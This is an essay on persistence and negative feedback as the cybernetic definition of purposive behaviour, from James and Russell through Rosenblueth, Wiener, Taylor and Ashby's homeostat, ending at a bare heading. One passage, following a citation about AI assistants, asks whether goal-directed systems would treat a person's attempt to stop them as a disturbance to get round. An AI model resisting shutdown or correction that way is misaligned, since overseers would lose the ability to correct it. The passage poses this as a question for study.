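# Persistence under varying conditions as the cybernetic definition of purposive behaviour

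## The same end by different routes

Goal-directedness is the property of a system that tends towards some end, such as an animal looking for food or a thermostat that holds a room at a steady temperature. On one long-standing account, a system has this property if it reaches the same end by different routes when conditions change or something pushes it off course. The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), illustrated the idea by contrasting iron filings with a lover. Filings fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly if nothing is in the way, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds a way round.

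In the same chapter, James compares a second pair, air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water into an upturned jar stay lodged under its bottom, although a short dip towards the rim would free them. A frog in the same place explores, swims back down and comes up outside the jar. James comments, "Again the fixed end, the varying means!"

The contrast provides a test. When conditions change, an intelligent agent changes its activity and still reaches the same end, whereas an inorganic thing ends up somewhere else. One undisturbed run can't distinguish the two, because Romeo and the filings look alike when nothing is in their way. An observer has to introduce an obstacle or find a case where one already exists.

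### A thermostat in three cases

A thermostat is about the simplest system that passes a version of this test. The metaphysician Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), lists it with people and house plants as arguably goal-directed. An ordinary thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that shrink at different rates as the air cools, so the strip bends, closes an electrical contact and starts the boiler. As the room warms towards the temperature set on the dial, say 20 degrees, the strip straightens and the boiler stops.

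On a cold night the air outside falls from 8 degrees to minus 2. The house loses heat faster, the boiler runs for more minutes in each hour, and the room stays near 20. A room at 20 degrees is the system's goal, where "goal" means the end state, or kind of state, that a system tends to reach or keep. The system doesn't need to contain a picture or description of that state. The frost is a disturbance, meaning any change that would carry the system away from its goal if nothing compensated for it. A change is still a disturbance when the system does compensate for it. In a well-heated house the room temperature hardly moves all night, and the disturbance shows only in the extra fuel burned.

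In this kind of control, which engineers call negative feedback, the difference between the present state and the goal drives action that reduces it. If the sign of the feedback were reversed, the boiler would heat a room that was already too hot. The regulator is the part of a system that counteracts disturbances in this way to keep some quantity within limits.

Now someone opens a window, and within a few minutes the room drops to 17 degrees. The boiler comes on and heats the room back to 20. This is persistence, which means returning to a course that leads to the goal after being pushed off it. The thermostat would also bring the room up to 20 if the household came home from a week away to find it at 9. Plasticity means reaching the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. A thermostat can reach 20 degrees from many starting points but only by burning fuel, whereas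 the frog under the jar has several routes to its goal.

Both have limits. If the window stays open in a hard frost, the boiler may run until morning with the room stuck at 14 degrees. A system's range of disturbances is the set of changes over which it still reaches its goal, and in every real system that range is limited.

In the last case, someone turns the dial down from 20 to 16. The boiler stays off until the room cools to 16, and the thermostat then holds it there as steadily as it held it at 20. The number on the dial is the setpoint, or reference, which is the value the feedback loop brings the temperature to. Turning the dial changed the room's temperature more than opening the window did, and the thermostat did not counteract the change.

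### Persistence before cybernetics

This machine would have been a problem for the writers from whom James took his test, because they used the test to tell minds from machines. The physiologists' stock example was a headless frog. When experimenters put acid on its right knee, the frog wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left. Pflüger and Lewes argued that no mere mechanism could do this, since the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. The German philosopher Liebmann made a similar argument about clocks. A slow clock does not notice its error and try to correct it, yet it obeys the laws of mechanics exactly as well as a good clock does.

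That is true of clocks, which have no part that compares their rate with a standard and acts on the difference. Liebmann's argument does not apply to a machine that has such a part. James declined to say whether these authors had reasoned well, but he kept their principle and called the pursuit of ends by chosen means "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". In his next chapter he concedes that the test might admit too much, since an outside observer might be unable to use it to tell reflexes from voluntary acts when both suit their ends. Some of his contemporaries concluded that feeling must govern reflexes too, and others that it has no effect even in voluntary action.

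Psychologists of the next generation disagreed about how large a role the idea should give to mind. William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, gave mind a large role. He insisted that a drive is "an active striving toward a goal", and he complained that American experimenters who studied drives and incentives would not say so.

Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes at Berkeley, had read McDougall as a student, for an ethics course that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry taught at Harvard. In the autobiographical sketch that Benbow Ritchie reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he recalls borrowing from Perry the observation that behaviour is "persistent and docile". "Docile" here means teachable, as Francis Irwin explained in his review of Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). Tolman gave the example of a cat that the psychologist Edward Thorndike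 had shut in a box. Its behaviour was persistent and docile relative to getting out. Tolman held that one cannot describe what the cat is doing without mentioning purpose, but he meant the word in a "quite non-metaphysical and non-teleological sense". Ritchie takes this to mean that purposes, for Tolman, are different ways of behaving and not different kinds of inner event. On that reading, even very simple animals can meet the criterion. By Irwin's account, Tolman thought that experiments could show both persistence and docility in *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal.

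The best illustration from Tolman's laboratory is an experiment by his student D. A. Macfarlane, which Gary Cziko describes in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*. Rats learned to swim through a maze to a box of food. Macfarlane then put in a raised floor, so they had to wade. If the rats had learned a series of swimming movements, each set off by a particular stimulus, they would have had to relearn the maze. They needed only one run to adjust, and after that they did as well wading as they had swimming, although almost everything about their muscular activity had changed. Cziko infers that they had learned where the food was and how to get there.

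Biologists had their own version of this definition, and the fullest list of marks comes from the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, in his 1945 book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*. An abridged chapter of the book appeared as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). Russell wrote that goal-directed action usually continues until the organism reaches its goal, and then stops. If one method fails, the organism may try another or make more use of the methods it still has. It can reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points, and conditions limit its activity without determining it.

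Russell's examples are more informative than his list. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached in a tube, first bends away from a stream of irritating particles. If they keep coming, it reverses the beat of the hairs that draw water towards it, then contracts into its tube, and finally detaches itself and swims off to build a new tube elsewhere, though the order can vary. A dung beetle that has lost both hind legs pushes its ball with the middle legs and the stumps. It is helpless without its forelegs, so there is a fairly exact limit to the disturbances it can overcome. Russell also applied the marks beyond behaviour. A newt that has lost the lens of its eye grows a new one from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo.

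Russell identified directiveness by its active persistence, its use of alternative means and its success in the face of difficulties. He did not count a stone that rolls downhill and stops, or an unstable physical system that settles into the same equilibrium from different starting points. Mechanistic psychologists doubted that there was any such distinction. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Clark Hull (1937) quoted with admiration an analogy by Albert Weiss. A raindrop may fall from leaf to leaf, reach the ground and take one path or another to the ocean. One could call reaching the ocean its purpose, but the word would mean only that virtually every drop gets there eventually. Weiss thought the so-called purposive behaviour of animals was the same sort of thing. Russell concluded instead that directiveness belongs to life alone and that neither mechanism nor human purpose explains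 it.

### What the cyberneticians added

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, entered this dispute in 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour under negative feedback. It was already known that animals reach fixed ends by varying means, and Tolman had removed most of the metaphysics from purpose eleven years earlier. But he had no good mechanism. As Cziko points out, Tolman still explained his rats' behaviour by long chains of stimulus and response inside the animal, the kind of account that the behaviour seemed to rule out. Feedback provided the missing mechanism. As João Dias Ferreira summarises it in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a system can sense the difference between its current state and a target state and act to reduce it, and this made purposiveness something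 that engineers could build.

An observer can apply the resulting criterion without first deciding what sort of thing the system is. It requires neither a mind nor a vital force, so a thermostat can meet it. This conflicts with Russell's view that no inorganic system shares the directiveness of living things. A defender of Russell could answer that a thermostat varies its effort but never its method. That is a fair answer for domestic thermostats, but a weaker one for machines that have more than one way of reaching their goal.

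The criterion also doesn't require a cause in the future. The oldest worry about explaining things by their ends was that if the boiler runs for the sake of a warm room, and the room is not yet warm, then something that has not happened seems to be producing something that has. James avoided the difficulty by letting the idea of the end, which exists now, help to determine the act. A thermostat has no ideas, but its strip and dial make the boiler respond at every moment to the present temperature and setting. Tugby adds, without relying on feedback, that an explanation by ends can be correct even if the end never comes about, and an event that never happens cannot have been a cause. A knife, for example, has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Similarly, the room with its window open to the frost never gets back to 20 degrees, but the thermostat's behaviour was still directed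 at heating it to 20 all night.

Ferreira observes, however, that feedback explains how behaviour stays directed at a target once that target is active, but not how one target among several becomes active or whether the system has the authority to act on it. He is writing about AI assistants that work for long periods on someone's behalf, and he wants each to have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down.

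The disturbances that James and Russell described were mostly walls, jars and injuries. People also block, redirect, modify and stop goal-directed systems, and all such acts can be called "human interference". Romeo may have to get past one of Juliet's relatives as well as a wall, and somebody may switch off the boiler instead of opening the window. If goal pursuit means compensating for disturbances, is a person who tries to stop the system one more disturbance?

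Anyone who answers yes should expect a system that is good at reaching its goal to be good at getting round people who try to stop it. Those who answer no may have different reasons. Some hold that the definition covers only certain disturbances, which need not include a person's order to stop. A correction may also change the goal, as turning a thermostat's dial does, rather than obstruct it, as opening a window does. Or resisting a person may require a model of that person, which a frog doesn't need to deal with a jar, nor a thermostat to deal with frost. Someone unpersuaded by these reasons can still ask whether a system could both pursue its goal strongly and accept correction.

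## Purpose as control by negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to show that one classification of behaviour fits both living things and machines, and that purpose belongs in it. Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. Their seven-page paper has no equations, yet Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, estimates that it is now the most cited modern work on teleology, the study of ends and purposes.

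### The divisions of behaviour

The classification starts from an object and its surroundings. The object's output is any change it produces in the surroundings, its input is any outside event that modifies it, and its behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the study of behaviour in this sense behaviouristic. It leaves out the object's internal structure, and they contrasted it with functional study, which is mainly about that structure. Almost everything behaves by this definition, so they narrowed the category by a series of divisions.

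Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy of its own output, even if it took that energy in earlier and stored it, and is otherwise passive. A thrown object is passive because all the energy of its flight comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that stays outside it.

Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo's goal, for example, would be contact with a ship. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they kept the concept because people choose a purpose when they act voluntarily. When someone decides to drink a glass of water, the movements follow without any command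 to particular muscles. Stimulating the motor cortex activates the outgoing nerve pathways without producing a purpose, and the three thought this was why physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary movement.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any particular final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. By contrast, they counted a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as intrinsically purposeful.

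The next division of purposeful behaviour depends on whether signals from the goal alter the action once it has begun. Engineers used "feedback" broadly for any output that returns as input, including positive feedback, in which the returning signal adds to the original one, as in an amplifier. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, the error-driven control used in a thermostat, and they reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. Their example of purposeful behaviour without feedback was a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake's eyes to guide.

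Continuous feedback is more effective, above all when the goal moves, but it can go wrong. Suppose, in an example not taken from the 1943 paper, that an object measures its distance from the goal once a second and moves back by *k* times that distance. If the error is *e*, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. An object 8 metres off with *k* = 0.5 has errors of 8, 4, 2 and 1. With *k* = 1.5 it overshoots each time but still closes in, with errors of 8, −4, 2 and −1. With *k* = 2.5 it corrects too strongly, and the errors grow from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects this strongly will swing more and more widely and miss its target. In the 1943 paper's terms, its feedback has become positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

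The same thing seems to happen in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder of movement at rest. But when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and his colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

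Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow finally divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it is reacting to. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. What an object can predict depends on its senses and internal organisation. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent gives it only spatial information. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guessed that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction and that humans perhaps can.

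The interest in prediction came from the war. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach the right height, and by then the aircraft might be two miles further on (Malapi-Nelson, 2015, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*). A gunner who aimed at the aircraft's current position would, like the amoeba, be following the target without predicting its path.

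### Why a feedback machine persists

Rosenblueth and colleagues define purpose by a final condition and teleology by control through error. They never define purpose as reaching the same end under varying conditions, but this persistence follows from their definition of teleology, because a machine that steers by its error responds to the error and not to its cause. A cross-current, a bad launch angle and a turn by the target ship all create a difference between where a torpedo is heading and where the target lies, and one mechanism corrects for all of them. In the numerical example, an object with *k* = 0.5 closes an 8-metre gap in the same way whether a gust created the gap or the object started at that distance, so one rule gives both persistence and plasticity.

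Negative feedback explains why a thermostat or a torpedo behaves as James's test requires, and also when such behaviour should fail. Correcting in the right direction isn't enough if the correction is too strong. Feedback can also correct only for disturbances that affect the error and leave the control loop working. A torpedo steers back if its nose is knocked aside, but if its fuel line is cut, it can no longer act on the error.

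Purposeful behaviour without feedback need not persist. If a frog jumps after a snake has begun its strike, the snake misses, although the strike was purposeful by the 1943 definition. The snake may strike again, but it cannot correct its course within a single strike, just as James's iron filings cannot go around the card that separates them from the magnet. Later writers such as Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel included the range of conditions in the definition, while the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby approached the matter through stability.

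### A behaviouristic paper about a mechanism

Feedback is an odd thing to include in a behaviouristic classification, because two objects can follow the same path to the same target when one is correcting itself and the other was simply well aimed. Nahas describes the cyberneticians' behavioural method as treating the internal workings as a black box. An observer who sees only one undisturbed run from outside the box cannot tell these two objects apart, or tell Romeo from the iron filings.

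An observer can learn more by moving the target halfway through the run, but must also push the object off course and see whether it comes back. The second test is needed because a gun that tracks an aircraft may follow its every turn without measuring where its own barrel is pointing. The 1943 definition of teleology does not mention persistence, but a strict behaviourist would have to look for persistence to apply it.

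Rosenblueth and colleagues did not always keep to such tests. They argued that the snake's strike lacks feedback because nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles. This argument depends on the snake's internal workings, but an experimenter could have reached the same conclusion from outside by moving the frog in mid-strike. The lapse is therefore one of method and does not undermine the distinction between behaviour with and without feedback.

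A second tension is harder to resolve. They wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they described purposeful behaviour that has none. They argued for the general claim on the grounds that an object can't attain a goal unless it receives some signals from the goal at some time. The snake meets that condition, since it sees the frog before it strikes. But this is not negative feedback as they defined it, because the error does not control the strike while it is under way. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that purposeful behaviour needs information about its goal.

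One could defend the stronger claim by considering a longer stretch of behaviour, so that a snake that misses and strikes again counts as correcting an error. This doesn't help with their other example, a machine that is insensitive to light but that someone has set to hit a luminous object. No signal from the object reaches the machine, and any signal there was went to the person who aimed it. It is then hard to see how this machine differs from the gun, which they had excluded because its goal was not intrinsic to it.

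### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noting that a perfectly static object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved. He was right, but the objection has little bearing on purpose. A motionless post supplies no energy, so its behaviour isn't active, and only active behaviour is classified as purposeful or not.

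He also complained that "correlation" had no definition, and took it to mean any mutual relation between two things. He granted that a more precise sense would not alter the argument. But the looseness does cause trouble. A wound clock supplies its own energy and stops at a definite interval after sunset, which is a definite correlation in time with another event. To keep the clock out of the purposeful class, one has to say that it was not striving to stop. Rosenblueth and colleagues did use the word "strives" here, but striving is close to what they were trying to define.

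Malapi-Nelson reports another objection, from Taylor, who imagined a torpedo that a ship pulls along by a rope attached to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo eventually hits the ship, and the rope corrects its course if something disturbs it, so it too ought to count as a teleological machine. The 1943 classification excludes the torpedo as passive because the ship supplies the energy, but a definition by persistence alone would include it.

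Part of the disagreement came from Taylor's reading of negative feedback. Taylor suggested restating the idea as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This leaves out the goal and the error. A runner whose exertion overheats him and slows him down would satisfy it, wherever he was running. Counterexamples to this wider notion do not necessarily count against the narrower one, which includes the goal and the error.

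Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They began by listing what he had attacked, including their criteria for purpose, their view of how the vague differs from the general, and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper. Their case on vagueness was weak, since in that paper they had themselves called the definition of purposeful behaviour relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless".

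According to Malapi-Nelson, Rosenblueth and Wiener dismissed some of Taylor's other objections as verbal, which is fair for the one about static objects. He thinks their strongest argument was that Taylor still relied on a Newtonian picture of physics, whereas causes in complex systems work non-linearly. But newer physics doesn't settle whether a torpedo on a rope has a purpose, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had already declared purposefulness to be independent of causality.

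Rosenblueth and Wiener made a better argument with an example from their reply, which is quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of Cziko's book. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. If the car turns after the man each time he jumps left or right, he has the same evidence of its purpose in both cases. The mechanical car needs no model of the man to do this. It only has to keep reducing the angle between its heading and the direction to him, so his attempts to escape are ordinary disturbances.

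The example is effective against anyone who thinks that a machine's behaviour could never be purposeful. It is less effective against the worry that observers read human purposes into machines, because the description already includes the "clear purpose". Taylor returned to this worry in a rejoinder. He accepted that the reply had removed some difficulties and that he should have given his own conception of purpose. He denied that leaving it out had weakened his criticisms, and he was right, since one can show that a definition fails without offering another.

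Taylor then put forward a conception of purpose based on desire and belief, which he said had been suggested to him by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse's paper *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. Ducasse had defended explanation by purposes but called for a stricter distinction between purpose and mechanism. Taylor also pointed out that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. This was a good point against authors who had based the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity and then defined it by what an observer may interpret.

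Taylor's own account had a weakness, however, because he allowed beliefs and desires to be tacit. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. But if someone can have a belief that shows only in what he does, a defender of the cyberneticians can ask why a torpedo does not tacitly believe that the ship is ahead of it. Taylor would need a criterion for belief that the man meets and the torpedo does not, and behaviour alone is unlikely to provide one.

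Taylor had a strong case that the cybernetic thesis was not original. He observed that a 1917 paper by Ralph Barton Perry, Tolman's teacher, had reviewed a virtually identical thesis and even used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own provisional definition, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, was closer to Taylor's. He defined an action as purposive when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. Nahas likewise traces the cybernetic account to the behaviourist philosophers and psychologists around Perry. The comparison between organisms and self-regulating machines was not new in 1943, though this does not affect whether the cybernetic definition is correct.

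Taylor's most lasting objection was that it is difficult to pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Nahas makes a related criticism today, arguing that a goal must have its origin in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. The cyberneticians can answer that the mechanism itself picks out a goal, namely the state in which the error is zero. (This works only if there is something for the error to be measured against, which is awkward when the thing sought does not exist.)

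But the goal we infer from the mechanism may not be the one its makers intended. Suppose a torpedo steers by sound, and the captain of the target ship drops a noisemaker into the water. The torpedo turns towards the noisemaker and hits it. If its goal was to hit the ship, the noisemaker was a disturbance that the torpedo failed to overcome. If its goal was to reach the loudest source of sound, it succeeded, and the captain redirected it without meeting any resistance.

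## Ashby on stability and regulation

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), W. Ross Ashby, who directed research at a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, asked which states a system returns to after something displaces it. His approach does not require deciding what a machine's goal really is. For example, an observer can describe how a torpedo turns towards a noisemaker without settling whether it missed its goal or reached it. Ashby had connected adaptation with equilibrium in a 1940 article, three years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their paper. In the book, which he revised in 1960, he tries to explain how a nervous system can be a machine and still learn behaviour that suits its surroundings.

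Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it. The grown cat sits where the warmth is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal. Ashby refused to say that the cat does any of this "because it will later be advantageous to the animal". He wanted to explain where apparently purposeful behaviour comes from, so starting from purposes would have been circular.

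### Stability in place of purpose

Ashby defines a system as a list of measurable quantities chosen by an observer, and its state as their values at one moment. The observer also marks out a region of possible states, and a course of behaviour that starts inside the region is stable if it never leaves. Suppose a bath's thermostat is set at 37 degrees and something warms the water to 40. If the thermostat works, we can predict that the temperature will stay between, say, 36 and 40 from then on. We can't give such limits if one component is in backwards, unless we bring in a new fact such as the melting point of the solder.

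A stable system responds to each displacement with a movement that counters it. A pendulum pushed to one side, for example, swings back toward the other. Ashby imagined a medieval scientist who concludes that the pendulum seeks the centre, and he was willing to call such behaviour "goal-seeking" as long as the term carried no metaphysical meaning. His usage is much more permissive than the 1943 classification, which would class the pendulum as passive because whoever pushed it supplied the energy.

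Ashby also applied the idea of stability to animals, and thought McDougall could hardly have found a clearer example of it. To show what is special about living things, McDougall had contrasted a billiard ball, which stays wherever it stops, with a guinea pig taken from its hole and put down on the grass. The guinea pig runs back, turns round again if someone pushes it away, and tries to get past any obstacle until it reaches the hole or runs out of energy.

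Ashby thought that even going around an obstacle did not require intelligence. He described a machine in which one variable cannot return directly to its resting value because a bar is in the way. The variable first moves further away, then a second variable changes and carries it past the bar, and then it returns. Someone who thought the machine was alive might admire its foresight. Ashby considered it reasonable to describe the machine either in terms of skill or only in terms of the laws of its construction.

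This partly answers James, whose iron filings never get round the card. Some lifeless things can get round obstacles if their construction provides a route. But a fixed route works only for the obstacles it suits, whereas James's frog explores until it finds a way out of the jar. To explain exploration, Ashby needed a machine that could change its own way of working.

### Essential variables

A dead guinea pig at the temperature of the surrounding air is very stable, so adaptation must involve more than stability. Ashby therefore picked out an animal's essential variables, the quantities that must stay within certain limits for it to survive. A man's systolic blood pressure is one of them, since a fall from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival. The essential variables are also closely linked. If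 a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

An experimenter can find the essential variables without first knowing what life is. Large changes in some quantities fade away, while large changes in the essential variables lead to growing deviations until the animal has become something very different. Survival means that the essential variables stay within their limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.

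Blood sugar is one of Ashby's examples. The tissues starve if its concentration falls below about 0.06 per cent, and a rise above about 0.18 per cent causes other harm. When the concentration falls too low, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal becomes hungry. When it rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of it. Ashby applied the same definition to houses and cars, whose roofs, stoves, springs and brakes keep some bodily quantity within narrower limits.

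The definition leaves out much behaviour that we would ordinarily call purposeful. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies meets James's test throughout the journey, but the journey does not keep the salmon's essential variables within their limits. Ashby set aside behaviour that serves the species rather than the individual. He also asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, but said only that the question was not easy to answer and that he was mainly concerned with simpler creatures.

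### Ultrastability

Ordinary negative feedback fails if someone reverses a connection in the loop. Ashby's example is an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the aeroplane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also increase the roll at first. But once the roll passed a certain limit, the pilot's internal connections would change, and keep changing until one arrangement brought the aeroplane level.

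Such a system contains what Ashby called step-functions, variables that stay constant for long periods and then jump to a new value. Each one jumps when the system's main variables reach a critical state, and each jump changes how the main variables affect one another. The jumps continue until one produces an arrangement that keeps the system away from critical states. Nothing in the machine compares the arrangements or predicts which will work. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each trial is "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different".

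Di Paolo's (2006) lecture slides describe ultrastability as double feedback. The organism and its surroundings constantly affect each other, and the essential variables also act on the organism's parameters when they go out of bounds. The critical states must lie well inside the fatal limits, or the animal will die before its parameters change. Ashby thought that *Stentor*, with its series of reactions to irritating particles, worked in this way.

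Ashby's system changes its connections while its limits stay fixed. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ultrastability differently when applying it to AI agents that carry out long tasks. In this version, a slow outer loop revises the permitted region itself if the system keeps leaving it. The difference matters for persistence because a system that can revise its limits may end its difficulties by settling for a new goal, whereas Ashby's can end them only by finding a new way to keep to the old limits.

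### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to check this reasoning. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angles of the four magnets from their central positions are the machine's main variables. Each unit sends the other three a current roughly proportional to its own magnet's deviation, and the currents it receives turn its magnet. One component on each incoming line sets the direction of the current, and another sets its strength.

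An operator can fix these settings by hand or leave them to a selector, a stepping switch with 25 positions. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four units has one selector, so there are 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit's magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's selector steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back.

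In the simplest trial, Ashby connected one unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung past the limit, the selector advanced one position, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

With two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a selector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, pushing magnet 2 upwards on the recorded trace also sent magnet 1 upwards. When Ashby reversed the connection he controlled, both magnets moved past their limits, and the selector's next position made the pair stable again. Pushing magnet 2 upwards now sent magnet 1 downwards, because the selector had compensated for Ashby's reversal by reversing the connection it controlled. When he repeated the procedure, the selector took three steps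 to restore stability.

In these experiments, Ashby deliberately interfered with the machine, and it regained stability. He compared the interference to moving a rat that has learned to turn right for food into a maze where the food is on the left. The connection he had reversed stayed reversed while the homeostat adjusted to it. The machine contained nothing that corresponded to Ashby or to his hand on the switch, and a wiring fault with the same effect would have set off the same search. Interference that left the magnets within their limits would not have set off a search, and neither would cutting the power, because the selectors need current to move.

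In another test Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. He had not thought of this complication when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, and the selectors moved until they reached settings that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because its stability had come to depend on the restriction.

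Ashby also used the homeostat to study training. He pushed magnet 1, and if magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he forced magnet 3 past its limit as a punishment. Magnet 2 moved in the same direction in the first two tests, and he applied the punishment both times. In the next three tests, it moved the opposite way.

The same mechanism therefore compensated for Ashby's interference in one experiment and produced the behaviour he wanted in another. In the training experiment, unlike the other, his next push depended on the machine's response, so an arrangement that gave the forbidden response could not remain stable while he kept to his rule. Ashby therefore counted the trainer as part of the system. Such a machine will not always defeat interference, because it settles into whatever arrangement keeps it within its limits, and a persistent trainer can ensure that only the arrangement he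 wants does so.

Finding a stable setting by trial can take far longer in systems with more parts than the four magnets. Suppose that each of *n* parts has an even chance of taking a suitable setting at each trial, and that all must do so at once. The average number of trials is then 2ⁿ, which is 16 for four parts but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ashby accepted that ultrastability was inadequate for large systems unless some of their variables could stay constant while others changed, and he gave much of the rest of the book to such systems.

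### The law of requisite variety

The homeostat shows one way of reaching a successful response. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) considered how many responses any regulator needs. He set out regulation as a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Each cell contains the outcome when that disturbance occurs and the regulator then gives that response.

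For example, an unheated house might be anywhere from 12 to 20 degrees, depending on which of nine kinds of night it is. Its heater has three settings. "Off" adds nothing, "low" adds 3 degrees and "high" adds 6. The bold figures show the choice of settings that keeps the temperature as constant as possible.

| Temperature without heating | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 15 | **18** |
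| 13 | 13 | 16 | **19** |
| 14 | 14 | 17 | **20** |
| 15 | 15 | **18** | 21 |
| 16 | 16 | **19** | 22 |
| 17 | 17 | **20** | 23 |
| 18 | **18** | 21 | 24 |
| 19 | **19** | 22 | 25 |
| 20 | **20** | 23 | 26 |

The best choices leave three temperatures, the fewest possible. No temperature appears twice in the same column, so each setting can produce a given temperature on only one kind of night. With three settings, the same temperature can occur on at most three kinds of night, so nine kinds of night need at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 temperatures. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

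Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities in a set its variety. He often measured it in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of that number, which turns division into subtraction. The nine disturbances have a variety of log₂ 9, or about 3.170 bits, and the three responses have log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The outcomes must therefore have at least 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is again three possibilities. To hold the house at a single temperature, the heater would need nine settings. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety".

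The short version omits the condition about repeated outcomes. If the walls were so thick that all nine nights left the house at 18 degrees, it would need no heater, and a regulator with one response would do perfectly well. Wang and colleagues state the inequality without this condition, and infer that an agent's capability is ultimately a matter of how many states it can cover. But the law gives only a minimum. A heater with nine settings that someone turns at random regulates nothing, so a regulator also needs some way of matching its responses to the disturbances. (In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.)

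A person can interfere with such a regulator by adding disturbances or removing responses. Opening a window makes the house behave as it would on a colder night, which may add a row to the table. Disabling the "high" setting removes a column. With nine disturbances and two responses, there must be at least five outcomes (nine divided by two, rounded up), and the remaining settings in this house can do no better than six. The law applies whether the "high" setting has worn out or someone has disabled it on purpose. It also does not determine which temperature the heater should maintain. Ashby distinguished regulation from control, in which someone chooses the outcome the regulator should produce.

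### No line between goals and resting states

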